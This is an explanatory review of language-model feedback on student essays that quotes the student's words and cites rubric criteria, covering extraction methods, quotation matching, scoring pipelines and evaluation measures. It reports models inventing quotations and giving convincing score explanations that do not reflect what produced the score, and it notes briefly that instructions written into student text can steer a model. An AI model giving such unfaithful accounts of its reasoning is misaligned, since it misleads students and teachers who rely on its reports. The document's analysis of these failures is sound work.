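# Automated feedback that quotes student work and cites the rubric: how it is made, how faithful it is and whether it helps

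## Feedback that quotes the student and cites the rubric: what it is and how it can fail

Automated feedback is commentary that a computer program writes on student work, such as an essay, a report or a short answer. Most of these programs now use a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to write text in response to instructions. Some programs quote the student's own words and name the item on the marking scheme that the comment concerns. The student can then compare the comment with the quoted words and decide whether it makes sense, and a teacher can do the same before the comment is sent.

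### Feedback, grades and rubrics

A grade sums up how good a piece of work is, whereas formative feedback is meant to help the student improve the work while there is still time. In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, a review of more than 100 publications, Shute (2008) defined it as information meant to change a learner's thinking or behaviour so that the learner learns more. According to Shute, effective feedback combines verification, which tells the learner whether an answer is right, with elaboration, which gives cues towards a better one. A bare grade gives at most verification, and Shute reported that grades that mainly compare students with their classmates tend to impede learning.

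A rubric is a written list of what a marker looks for in a piece of work, and each item in it is a criterion. Strictly, a rubric also describes the work at several levels of quality, often four or five, but in many automated systems the word means a plain list of yes-or-no items. Feedback that cites a criterion needs a rubric where the marker decides on each criterion separately, though some rubrics call for only one overall decision.

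Criteria also differ in how much of the answer they reveal. A teacher can hand out "Supports claims with relevant evidence" in advance, and it fits hundreds of assignments. A criterion that names the facts an answer should contain fits only one assignment and gives the answer to any student who sees it, so a comment based on it has to direct the student towards the missing fact without simply stating it.

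### An invented example

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tried out a system called FeedbackWriter in a university economics course. One assignment there asked students to analyse either a minimum price for almond milk or a tax on the water that farms use. The student answer below is invented, as are the comments on it, but its two criteria follow two items from that course's rubric. The student has chosen the water tax and writes:

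1. "A water tax makes almonds cost more to grow."
2. "Shoppers will pay more for almond milk."
3. "Some will switch to oat milk, because the two are substitutes."
4. "Farmers will use less water, so the tax works."

Sentence 3 meets criterion A, which requires the student to say that buyers treat almond milk and oat milk as substitutes, meaning that some people will switch to one when the other gets more expensive.

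To meet criterion B, the student must say that buyers and producers both bear the tax. The answer says this only about buyers, in sentence 2. Sentence 1 mentions the cost of growing almonds, but growers who pass the whole increase on to shoppers bear none of it, and the student doesn't say whether they do. If each criterion is worth one point, the answer earns one out of two.

Good feedback on criterion A links five things: a quotation ("the two are substitutes"), the criterion it bears on, a judgement (met), a score (one point) and advice, perhaps that the student explain how the switch to oat milk affects almond growers. The quoted words are a span, meaning any continuous stretch of the student's text used as evidence. Separate comments on criteria A and B count as two feedback units because each makes one self-contained statement about one aspect of the answer.

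FeedbackWriter follows much the same order. For each rubric item, the program searches for relevant sentences, checks whether the essay satisfies the item and drafts a message. Lu and colleagues based this order on the work of five teaching assistants, whom they followed through 20 hour-long sessions. The assistants skimmed for relevant sentences, weighed them against the criterion and only then wrote. For a student who had discussed only the consumers' side of the tax, the program drafted a question about who was bearing the burden and a suggestion to think about both sides of the market. Students received AI-mediated feedback, meaning that a teaching assistant could adopt, edit or dismiss each draft before it reached them. The assistant had to fill in the score personally.

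Other systems do not involve a person. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one they built, in which a language model writes the feedback first and the score last, in a single response. A program can also produce the score first and the explanation afterwards. A reader who sees only the finished comment cannot tell which came first.

### How scoring programs came to give reasons

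For decades automated scoring produced little more than a number. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, trace the field back to Ellis Page, who in 1966 scored 276 high school essays from 32 measurable features and reached a correlation of 0.65 with the average human score. Page called such features "proxes", or approximations. A count of rare words, for example, tends to go together with good word choice but does not measure it. The testing organisation ETS has run its e-rater system since 1999, according to *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026). E-rater combines features for grammar, style and organisation in a regression formula. From about 2016 neural networks often predicted scores better without hand-picked features, but they made it hard to tell what had contributed to any one score. Beigman Klebanov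 and Madnani point out that this is a problem for testing bodies, which must be able to explain a score to the person who received it. Some kept the simpler formulas for that reason.

Feedback developed more slowly. Page had already imagined a printout that listed misspellings and overused words. *Formative Essay Feedback Using Predictive Scoring Models* (Woods, Adamson and colleagues, 2017) described Revision Assistant, a commercial product that used its scoring model to pick out sentences where a revision might change the predicted score, then attached comments that experts had written beforehand. In *eRevise* (2019), Zhang, Magooda and colleagues counted the pieces of evidence in essays by 10- to 12-year-olds and used the counts to choose two of four ready-made messages. They reasoned that students seldom learn how to revise from a score alone. They wanted the messages to include excerpts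 from the student's essay, but had not yet built that.

Language models removed the need for ready-made messages. They can write the comment, choose the quotation and give the score together. However, Jin and colleagues warn that training a model for scoring accuracy alone may make its feedback worse. They therefore added a second training signal from a model judge, a language model that rates or checks a language model's output. Their judge checked each piece of feedback against 166 yes-or-no items.

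When scores came from a regression formula, a specialist could see how much each feature had added to the score. A language model explains a score by generating more text, which may or may not describe how the model reached it.

### Four ways the feedback can go wrong

Suppose the program tells the student, "You rightly note that 'growers and shoppers share the cost', so you meet criterion B", but the student wrote nothing like that. The invented quotation leads the student to overlook a gap in the answer. A quotation match, which is a mechanical search of the student's text for the quoted words, catches this error. It also flags harmless slips, such as "the two milks are substitutes" in place of "the two are substitutes".

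A real quotation can also mislead. For example, a comment might say, "You show that producers bear part of the tax: 'Farmers will use less water'." The quoted words appear verbatim in sentence 4, so they pass the quotation match, and because they mention farmers, the comment looks right at a glance. But using less water is not the same as bearing a tax, so the comment lacks support, meaning that the quoted span, read in context, does not give good reason to accept it. A checker has to understand both the sentence and the economics behind the criterion to notice this.

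The most useful comment on this answer may be one that points out an omission and so has nothing to quote: "You have not yet said who, apart from shoppers, bears the tax." Sentence 2 shows where the missing point could go, but only reading all four sentences can confirm that it is missing. A program that must attach a quotation to every comment will either drop this one or attach a sentence that does not support it. Omissions are common. All four sample mistakes that Lu and colleagues print from their economics course concern something the student failed to discuss or develop.

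Programs also report omissions that do not exist. Jia, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, give the example of feedback that tells a student to add a test plan when the report already has one. They call this an intrinsic hallucination, which is generated content that contradicts the student's text. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the text neither supports nor contradicts. In feedback on the almond answer, "You never mention oat milk" would be intrinsic, because sentence 3 mentions it. "You have improved a lot since your last essay" would be extrinsic even if it were true, because the four sentences contain no evidence either way. The two types together made up roughly a quarter of the feedback content that Jia and colleagues examined.

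In the last failure, which is the hardest to see, the feedback quotes a sentence that did not determine the score. Suppose the program awards one point out of two and explains, "You earn this point because you say that 'the two are substitutes'." The quotation is accurate and relevant, and the student does meet criterion A. But if the answer still gets one point after sentence 3 is deleted, the explanation is in doubt, because the score did not depend on that sentence. It may have depended on something else, such as length. Woods and colleagues found that on some essay sets, a model given only each essay's length came close to 0.8 in agreement with the human scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A program that had learned to reward length could give this answer the right score and then cite sentence 3 as the reason.

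Human markers may do something similar. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) analysed 400 records of tutors marking stories by secondary school students. Removing the passages the tutors had cited barely changed a score rebuilt from those records. The researchers rebuilt the score with their own formula, so the result is better evidence about how the tutors' notes relate to each other than about how the tutors decided on their marks.

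The table sets the four comments side by side, on the assumption that deleting sentence 3 left the score unchanged.

| Comment | Are the quoted words in the answer? | Do they support the comment? | Is the comment true of the answer? | Did the words affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Growers and shoppers share the cost" meets criterion B | No | No | No | No |
| "Farmers will use less water" shows that producers bear the tax | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
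| The producers' side is missing | No quotation | Does not apply | Yes | Does not apply |
| "The two are substitutes" earned the point for criterion A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### True of the text, true of the score, or just convincing

A comment is faithful to the text when the student's work supports all of the comment's claims about it. The comment with the invented quotation and the one with the misused sentence about farmers are both unfaithful. The comment about the omission is faithful, even though it quotes nothing.

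An explanation is faithful to the scoring when it names what produced the score. In the case above, the comment that credits sentence 3 is faithful to the text but not to the scoring. An explanation is plausible when it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful to the scoring. All four comments could seem plausible on a quick reading.

Researchers use "faithfulness" for two of these properties. Jia and colleagues use it to mean agreement with the student's text. They distinguish this from factuality, or agreement with facts about the world, because a comment can describe an answer correctly and still get the economics wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind a model's output.

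Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness in this second sense by looking at an explanation. If people already understood how the model had reached its decision, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. When schools test a feedback tool, teachers can check its comments against the essays, but they cannot learn whether its explanations of scores name the real causes, however many they read and approve.

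There are ways to test what really caused a score, but none is settled, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes this as an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so the tests are indirect. They rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against expecting a plain yes or no on whether an explanation is faithful. If sentence 3 accounts for part of a score, for example, an explanation that cites it is partly faithful.

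How much this matters depends on what the feedback is for. When a score decides a course grade or a university place, a student who challenges it needs the actual reason, and a convincing but false one is worse than none. The stakes are lower for a comment on a draft. Advice to say who else bears the tax will improve the almond answer whatever produced the score, and eRevise did not show students a score at all. But when students see a score and revise to raise it, a false reason wastes their effort, as when a student polishes sentence 3 for a program that rewards length.

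### The measures that studies report

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a program finds things, such as the sentences in an essay that are relevant to a criterion. Suppose a teacher marks six sentences as relevant, and the program picks four, three of which are among the teacher's six. Precision is the share of the program's picks that are right, which is three out of four, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the relevant sentences that the program found, which is three out of six, or 0.5. F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.6. It is low if either is low, so a program cannot score well by picking every sentence or only the safest one.

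Cohen's kappa measures how far two markers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two markers decide whether each of 100 answers meets criterion B, and they agree on 80. If each says "met" half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance (80 − 50 = 30) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (100 − 50 = 50), which is 0.6.

Quadratic weighted kappa adapts this to scores on a scale by penalising each disagreement in proportion to the square of the gap, so large disagreements count more than small ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, a gap of three points has a penalty of 1 and a gap of one point has a penalty of one ninth. If a program differs from the human score by one point on 36 essays and matches it on all the others, its penalties add up to 4. If pairing the same scores at random would give a total of 16, the quadratic weighted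 kappa is 1 minus 4/16, or 0.75.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows a common convention that calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 good and higher ones very good. Reported values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 65 studies reviewed, so asking how well language models score essays in general makes little sense. Jin and colleagues report 0.803 for their system on the ASAP essays, a public collection of nearly 13,000 that many studies use. Li and colleagues also caution against treating correlation as agreement. A program that marked every essay exactly one point too low would correlate perfectly with the human scores but never match them.

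Human markers are the usual but imperfect standard of comparison. In the Revision Assistant data, agreement between pairs of expert markers was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The program's figure was often higher, but Woods and colleagues explain that the comparison favours the program because its figure measures agreement with final scores, which vary less than any single marker's. A third expert settles any disputes before a score is final.

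Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If one group's revised essays average 80 marks and another's 75, and the marks within each group have a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5. Lu and colleagues describe an effect of that size as moving a student from the 50th to roughly the 70th percentile.

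## How a model finds and quotes the relevant passage

A program that comments on the almond answer must first find the words relevant to each criterion. It can prompt the language model either to copy those words or to give their location, and this choice affects which mistakes are possible.

### What goes in and what comes out

In a simple design, ordinary software splits the student's text into sentences and numbers them. It then sends the model the numbered sentences, one rubric criterion and an instruction to find the passages relevant to that criterion. Sending one criterion at a time makes clear which criterion each passage belongs to.

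For criterion A, on almond milk and oat milk as substitutes, the model can return the evidence in three forms:

- a sentence number: 3
- a pair of character positions: 124 to 146, counting spaces and treating the answer as one paragraph
- copied words: "the two are substitutes"

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) explain in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that these models have no built-in way to refer to a part of their input. If a model gives a passage's number or position, software can fetch the words from the student's text. Having the model copy the passage is riskier, because it generates the words afresh and they may not match the original.

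### Ways to obtain the quotation

The simplest way to get a quotation is to ask the model to copy the relevant words. But Semin and colleagues point out that models tend to "fix" text as they copy it, correcting typos, changing capital letters and sometimes correcting factual errors, and student writing often has plenty to correct. Copied words can also be ambiguous. If the model returns "milk" and the word appears in sentences 2 and 3, software cannot determine which one was quoted. In a test with many repeated phrases, having the model also specify which occurrence it was quoting raised the F1 of GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, from 0.48 to 0.76.

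The model can also copy out the whole text with tags around the relevant words. In *Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Mulcaire and Madnani (2025) used this method on texts from English exams to label "shell" language, the connecting phrases that hold a text together without adding to its content.

Semin and colleagues tested the methods on marking grammatical errors in 504 texts by learners of English. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.37 with tags, 0.22 by copying and 0.08 by giving character positions. These scores also reflect how hard the errors are to find, but the texts and the model were the same for each method. Giving positions scored lowest because a model processes text in chunks that often contain several characters, so it can only estimate character counts. Tagging requires more output than copying. By the researchers' formulas, marking five 80-character quotations in a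 2,500-character essay takes about 2,640 characters of output with tags and about 560 by copying.

Numbering the text beforehand helps the model locate a passage. When Semin and colleagues inserted position numbers before the words, GPT-5-mini's F1 on the learner texts rose from 0.08 to 0.27. Numbering sentences is simpler, because the model only has to choose from a short list. Software then inserts the chosen sentence exactly as the student wrote it, including any spelling mistakes. The model can still choose the wrong sentence, and the student sees a whole sentence even when four words would be enough. Some students also leave out full stops, so a single "sentence" can run for half a page.

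Structured output makes the model respond in a fixed form, such as a list of entries with one field each for the criterion, the quotation and the judgement. Software can then read the response, but the form doesn't stop the model from inventing a quotation. A form that accepts only the numbers 1 to 4 does prevent the model from citing a fifth sentence. Structured output can also reduce accuracy. GPT-5-mini's F1 for copying from the learner texts fell from 0.22 to 0.20 when it was used. Semin and colleagues noticed that without a fixed form, models sometimes reason in writing before they answer, which can improve the answer.

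Semin and colleagues developed a method called LogitMatch that forces the model to copy exactly when it quotes. The first chunk of the quotation must occur somewhere in the student's text, and after that the model can only continue from that point or close the quotation. On the learner texts, this raised the F1 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.12 to 0.17. The method has to change the model's probabilities for the next chunk, and OpenAI does not give outsiders access to these for GPT-5-mini, so it suits models that a school or developer runs on its own computers.

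Model providers also offer citation functions. Anthropic's *Citations*, the current developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a function that splits plain text into sentences. The model outputs a compact reference, which software converts into the quoted words and their start and end positions. For PDFs, the function gives page numbers. For shorter or longer quotations, a developer can split the text into blocks beforehand and get back block numbers. The developer can also supply the essay and the rubric as separate documents, and each citation then shows its source.

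According to Anthropic, the function will not cite a document or location that the developer did not supply. In the company's own tests, its citations had higher precision and recall than those requested through the prompt. But for criterion A it would return all of sentence 3 unless the developer had divided the text into smaller pieces. Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for every item requested, and warns that the function may produce few or no citations if the developer asks for only JSON, a common structured format.

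| Method | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free copying | Nothing | Altered, invented or ambiguous quotations |
| Copying into structured output | Most unreadable responses | The same as for free copying |
| Tagging the whole text | Ambiguity about which occurrence | Altered wording anywhere in the copy |
| Character positions | Altered wording | Positions that cut words in half or miss the passage |
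| Sentence numbers | Altered or invented wording | The wrong sentence, or more text than needed |
| Forced copying | Altered or invented wording | The wrong passage, or ambiguity about which occurrence |
| Provider's citation function | Locations outside the supplied documents | The wrong passage, or no citation |

All seven methods can return a real passage that does not support the comment.

### The quotation match, step by step

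If the model copies words, software should check them with a quotation match, which can work like this:

1. Normalise both texts. Make all quotation marks straight, reduce each run of spaces or line breaks to one space, and change capitals to lower case.
2. Search the student's text for the quotation. If it is there, accept it.
3. If it is not there, find the stretch of the student's text that is closest to it. Count the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. This count is the edit distance.
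4. Divide the edit distance by the length of the quotation. Accept the quotation if the result is no higher than a chosen threshold, and otherwise reject it.

The table shows the results for three quotations from the almond answer, with a threshold of 10% chosen for illustration.

| Quotation from the model | Found in step 2? | Edit distance and length | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The two are substitutes" | Yes, after the capital T becomes lower case | 0 of 23 | 0% | Accept |
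| "the two milks are substitutes" | No | 6 of 29 | 21% | Reject |
| "growers and shoppers share the cost" | No | 18 of 35 | 51% | Reject |

About half of the invented quotation matches by accident, because sentence 1 ends with "grow" and sentence 2 starts with "Shoppers". Very short quotations match by accident even more easily. "Tax" alone would match almost any answer to this assignment, so it is sensible to require a minimum length.

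A developer might raise the threshold to 25% to accept the altered quotation, which is harmless, but a loose threshold also accepts changes that reverse the meaning. Suppose another student writes, "Growers do not bear the whole tax, because shoppers pay more too," and the model quotes this as "Growers do bear the whole tax, because shoppers pay more too". Dropping "not" and its space gives an edit distance of 4 in a 60-character quotation, or 7%, so the quotation passes even at a 10% threshold.

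A stricter threshold of 5% would catch the missing "not" but would also reject harmless corrections. Suppose a third student writes, "Some will swich to oat milk, becuase the two are substitues." The model silently corrects all three misspellings. The edit distance is also 4, in 61 characters, so the share is again 7%. A threshold of 10% would accept both quotations and one of 5% would reject both, although only the missing "not" reverses the student's meaning.

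Comparing the texts word by word works better here. Each misspelt word closely resembles a word in the quotation, but "not" has no counterpart, so software can reject any near match in which a whole word is missing or added. This rule fails when the change is inside a word, as when "can't" becomes "can". The software can also display the matching passage from the student's text instead of the model's copy. The student then sees "do not bear", even if the model based its comment on the opposite.

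A quotation can match a student's words exactly and still reverse their meaning by leaving out a "not". The words "bear the whole tax" appear in the second student's sentence, but they start just after the "not". An ellipsis can also remove the "not". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, checked quotations that models took from medical guidelines. They accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments all occurred in the source in the original order, ignoring fragments under ten characters and requiring at least two others. That rule would accept "Growers do … bear the whole tax".

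The check can also reject genuine quotations. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), researchers used a model to collect facts about plants and animals, then searched the source texts for 5.4 million quotations the model had produced. About 90% passed. Some of the rest were genuine but failed because the software had put a backslash before each quotation mark in the stored text. The same could happen with an essay that quotes a novel, so a failed match is a reason to look again, not proof that the model invented the words.

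A feedback program already has the student's text, so a plain search of that text can find every quotation that differs from it. There is little reason to give this job to another language model. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which a GPT-5 system checked legal citations and caught 83% of the misquotations, but that system had to search legal databases and the web for its sources.

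### What has no passage to quote

The almond answer does not meet criterion B because it leaves out the producers' share of the tax, and no quoted passage can show an omission. The model therefore needs a way to return "no passage found", so the quotation field in a structured form should be optional.

Before today's language models, Mizumoto, Ouchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic Score Prediction and Justification Identification in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, trained a program to select the words that earned each point. They added a dummy word to the text, standing for "no evidence", which the program could select when an answer had earned nothing on a criterion.

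An empty result can also mean that the program missed something. *Enhancing Multi-Domain Automatic Short Answer Grading through an Explainable Neuro-Symbolic Pipeline* (2024) compared two methods of marking the words that justify a score. One found nothing in 217 cases and the other in only four, which suggests that most of the 217 were failures of the first method. However, the second method returned an average of 1.78 duplicate passages per answer. Before a program tells a student that something is missing, it should search again, preferably with a different method.

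A quotation can still show where the missing point belongs, as sentence 2 does for criterion B. Because a gap contains no text to copy, Semin and colleagues told the model to copy the word just before each missing word in the learner texts, and software then moved the position forward. A comment with such a quotation should make clear that the quoted words mark a place and are not evidence of the mistake.

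Organisation is a quality of the whole text, so a single quotation can only illustrate it. Connecting phrases such as "on the other hand" are easy to quote, but an essay can be full of them and still be badly organised. Listing each paragraph's opening sentence in order is more informative because it shows the student how the argument progresses, though a reader still needs the whole text to judge whether the order works.

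Some points are spread over several sentences. A student might meet criterion B by discussing shoppers in one paragraph and growers in another. Models often join such pieces into a single quotation. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions and answers on Canadian law, found that the Nemotron model often joined the opening of a legal provision to a later subparagraph and left out the text between them. A search for the whole quotation would have treated it as invented, so *GRACE* accepted a quotation if all its pieces occurred word for word in the law.

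Joining pieces of a student's answer with an ellipsis is risky because it can change the meaning. "Shoppers will … use less water" combines two real pieces of the almond answer in their original order, but the student wrote that farmers will use less water. It is safer for the model to return each piece as a separate span and for software to check and display each span on its own.

### Handwritten work

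A person or a model must transcribe a handwritten essay before its text can be searched. Suppose the student writes "oat milk" and the transcript has "goat milk". If the model quotes "goat milk", the quotation match accepts it because the words are in the transcript, although the student never wrote them. If the transcribing model silently corrects spelling, a comment can also praise the spelling of words the student misspelled and include a quotation that matches the transcript.

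The same can happen with print. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares transcripts of a printed document. The testers had planned to use the text stored in the PDF as the correct version, but found systematic errors in it. They could settle disagreements only by looking at the page.

Some systems skip the transcript and give the model pictures of the pages. *Agentic AI for Rubric-Aligned Feedback on Handwritten Student Essays* (2026) compared four such systems on essays by undergraduates writing in a second language. Without a transcript, software has no text to search for a matching quotation. Anthropic's citation function likewise cannot cite scanned pages without extractable text. The surest way to check a quotation from handwriting is to show the picture of the line beside the typed words so that the student or teacher can compare them.

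### How accurate extraction is

A quotation can be wrong because the model chose the wrong passage or because it copied the right one inaccurately. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn analyse about 5,500 transcription mistakes by two models and similarly separate failures to identify the requested information from failures to present it correctly. Most studies of student work measure only errors in choosing the passage or combine the two kinds of error.

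The early work was on short answers, where researchers call the words that earn a point a justification cue. Mizumoto and colleagues had experts mark these cues in 12,600 answers by Japanese high school students to six reading questions. Their program weighted each word as it scored an answer and took the highest-weighted words as the cue. When trained only on the scores of 100 answers, it identified cues with an F1 of 0.35. Training it on the experts' cues for those answers as well raised F1 to 0.76. Adding the overall scores of 1,600 answers improved the program's scoring but not its choice of cues.

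On one of the six questions, the researchers also compared answers where most of the words in the program's cue were right with answers where most were wrong. The program's scores agreed with the human scores much more closely in the first group (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.84) than in the second (0.18). This correlation does not show that better cues caused the closer agreement, but it suggests that a score is less reliable when the quotation is poor.

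In *Japanese-English Sentence Translation Exercises Dataset for Automatic Grading* (2024), annotators who marked cues in students' translations agreed with each other at an F-score of 0.92, which sets a high standard for this task. Later work moved from scores towards feedback. For *Automatic Feedback Generation for Short Answer Questions using Answer Diagnostic Graphs* (2025), researchers marked cues for finer sub-criteria in an expanded version of the 2019 data, so that a program could comment on each sub-criterion.

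Language models could find cues without hundreds of marked answers. Yoon (2023), in *Short Answer Grading Using One-shot Prompting and Text Similarity Scoring Model*, gave GPT-3.5 one worked example and asked it to extract the parts of science answers that addressed each sub-question. It found 195 of 216 passages, or 90%. The test was lenient, because a passage counted as correct if it contained all the words Yoon had marked. A model that always returned the whole answer would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's passages averaged 10.4 words, compared with 8.4 for Yoon's.

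Schools that do not want to send student work to an outside company can run small open models on their own computers. In a 2026 conference paper, *Scalable Argumentative Writing Support*, Buddarapu, Babalola and Lynch tested six of these models on 1,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Each model had to copy the essay's opening word for word, including any errors. The researchers compared its copy with the opening that human annotators had marked. They used cosine similarity, which measures closeness in meaning, and BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

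| Model | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o (large, for comparison) | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Buddarapu and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini surpassed GPT-4o at this task, but Phi-4-mini did so only on cosine similarity. It came slightly behind on BLEU, which is closer to a test of copying. Neither measure shows how many quotations were exact. A quotation that drops a "not" can score high on both, while an exact quotation that runs one sentence too long loses points on BLEU. The results do show that small models can find roughly the right passage, though the smallest one could not. GPT-4o is now an old model, so we can infer little about the best current models from this comparison.

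Direct counts of misquotation come from other fields. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. They then checked whether each quotation matched the guidelines, allowing for ellipses and differences in formatting. For eleven of the models, at least 94% of the quotations matched. Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly, and practically all of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotations matched. The other three models were small or older, and their match rates were 66% for GPT-4.1-mini, 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

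Good current models rarely misquote clean text, but a cheap one can get a third of its quotations wrong. Medical guidelines are professionally edited, which leaves a model little to correct when it quotes them. Student essays contain more errors, so misquotation is probably more common there, and most common for the students who make the most spelling mistakes.

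## How a quoted passage becomes a judgement on a criterion and a score

Once a program has an accurate quotation, it must determine whether the quoted words meet the criterion and how many points to award. In the almond answer, it has to go from "the two are substitutes" to "criterion A is met" and then to one point out of two. Developers arrange these steps in different ways, and the arrangement affects how much a reader can infer from the explanation.

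### Evidence first or score first

A language model writes its response in order, and each word depends on the words before it. If a program requires the score first, the model generates it before writing any explanation, so the explanation cannot influence the score. The model then writes an explanation to fit the score, though that explanation may still be right.

When the model writes the quotation first, then the judgement and then the score, the quotation and judgement can influence the score, but nothing ensures that they do. The model still has the whole answer as input, so the score may depend on the answer's length or style and have little to do with the quoted passage. Many current models also reason at length before they start the visible response, so they may reach a score before they write the quotation.

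Developers can restrict the scoring step by sending only the extracted passages to a second model. But if the search missed sentence 3, the student loses the point for criterion A, and the second model cannot detect the omission because it never receives the full answer. Developers can also have a model judge each criterion and use ordinary software to add up the points. The score then always follows from the judgements, though a judgement may still rest on something other than the quotation.

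| Arrangement | What it ensures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score, then explanation | The written explanation did not influence the score | Whether the explanation gives the real reason |
| Evidence, judgement, then score | The evidence could influence the score | Whether it did |
| The scoring model receives only the extracted passages | The score depends on those passages | Whether the passages are complete |
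| Software adds up the judgements | The score follows from the judgements | Whether the judgements follow from the quotations |

In any of these arrangements, instructions that a student writes into the text can influence the model, so the program must treat that text as data.

### Splitting a criterion and adding up the items

A broad criterion such as "Explains who bears the tax" leaves the marker to decide how much explanation is enough. Yes-or-no items leave less room for interpretation. Criterion B of the almond assignment splits into two:

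- B1: the answer says that buyers bear part of the tax.
- B2: the answer says that producers bear part of the tax.

Each item needs its own quotation or a finding that nothing in the answer supports it. Telling the student that sentence 2 supports B1 but nothing supports B2 is more informative than "criterion B: not met".

A weighted sum turns the items into a score. Jin and colleagues use one to rate feedback, but the same formula works for a student's answer:

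share of marks earned = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

There are k items. For each item, c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not, and w is the item's weight. Suppose item A has a weight of 1, and items B1 and B2 have weights of 0.5 each. If the answer meets A and B1 but not B2, its share is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 2 = 0.75, or 1.5 points out of two.

But the original rubric gave this answer only one point, because criterion B required both halves. Splitting a criterion can therefore change the score even when every judgement stays the same:

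| Rule | Calculation | Points out of two |
|---|---|---|
| B needs both halves | 1 + 0 | 1.00 |
| Half a point for each half of B | 1 + 0.5 + 0 | 1.50 |
| A, B1 and B2 count equally | 2 × (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 | 1.33 |

With equal weights, B accounts for two thirds of the marks only because it has two items. Jin and colleagues weight all their items equally, so the seven items on coverage in one of their lists count for more than twice as much as the three on safety. Overlapping items cause a similar problem. If one item gives credit for mentioning oat milk and another for saying that people will switch to it, sentence 3 earns credit twice.

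Some rubrics award points by counting items in a student's answer. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a school science test, which in effect awards one point for a valid conclusion and one for each suggested improvement to the investigation, up to two improvements. Organisation is harder to split into items because it is a quality of the whole text.

### Systems that extract evidence before scoring

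In *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, Chu, Kim and colleagues (2024) used two models to score essays. A large model, such as GPT-3.5, read the essay and the rubric and wrote a short assessment, or rationale, for each trait, such as content or organisation. A smaller model trained on human scores then read the essay and the rationales and predicted a score for each trait. When the smaller model was T5, GPT-3.5's rationales raised its average quadratic weighted kappa on the ASAP essays from 0.695 to 0.708. Flan-T5, a variant of T5, improved more, from 0.626 to 0.695, but the rationales made it slightly worse on a second collection of essays.

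Chu and colleagues also trained the smaller models on the rationales alone. Most reached over 80% of the agreement they had achieved with the essays alone, so the rationales contained much of the information needed for scoring. A model called Pegasus reached only 40% to 50%. When the researchers left out the rationale for one trait, the models usually scored that trait less well, but T5 scored organisation almost as well without its rationale. A program could therefore show a student a rationale about organisation that had made little difference to the score.

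Wang and colleagues' system, AutoSCORE, replaces the free-form rationale with a form that one model fills in for each answer. For the science test, the model records whether there is a valid conclusion and how many improvements the student suggests. A second model assigns the score from the form, the rubric and the original answer. It can use the answer to correct mistakes in the form.

Wang and colleagues tested AutoSCORE on 6,656 short answers and essays by American school students. With GPT-4o, quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.63 on the English answers and from 0.25 to 0.34 on the essays, but fewer than 30% of its essay scores matched the human score exactly. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, improved from 0.43 to 0.58 on the essays but got worse on the science answers (0.53 to 0.50) and the biology answers (0.70 to 0.66). Wang and colleagues suggest that the biology task, whose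 rubric mostly required counting key points, was too simple to benefit from the extra step, while mistakes in the form could still make the scores worse.

Such mistakes were fairly common. Two trained annotators checked a fifth of the science answers. The form was right about the valid conclusion in 90% of them, but gave the correct number of improvements to the experimental design in only 72%. An improvement can be worth a point, so a wrong count can lead to a wrong score.

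Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, address a different weakness, which is that a model may interpret the same rubric differently when the wording of the prompt or the order of the criteria changes. Their system, RULERS, has three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, with rules about the evidence that each item requires. Software locks the checklist and uses the same one for every student.
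2. The model reads the student's text, which software has split into units such as sentences. It rates each item as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. Software checks the evidence against the text and adds up the ratings.
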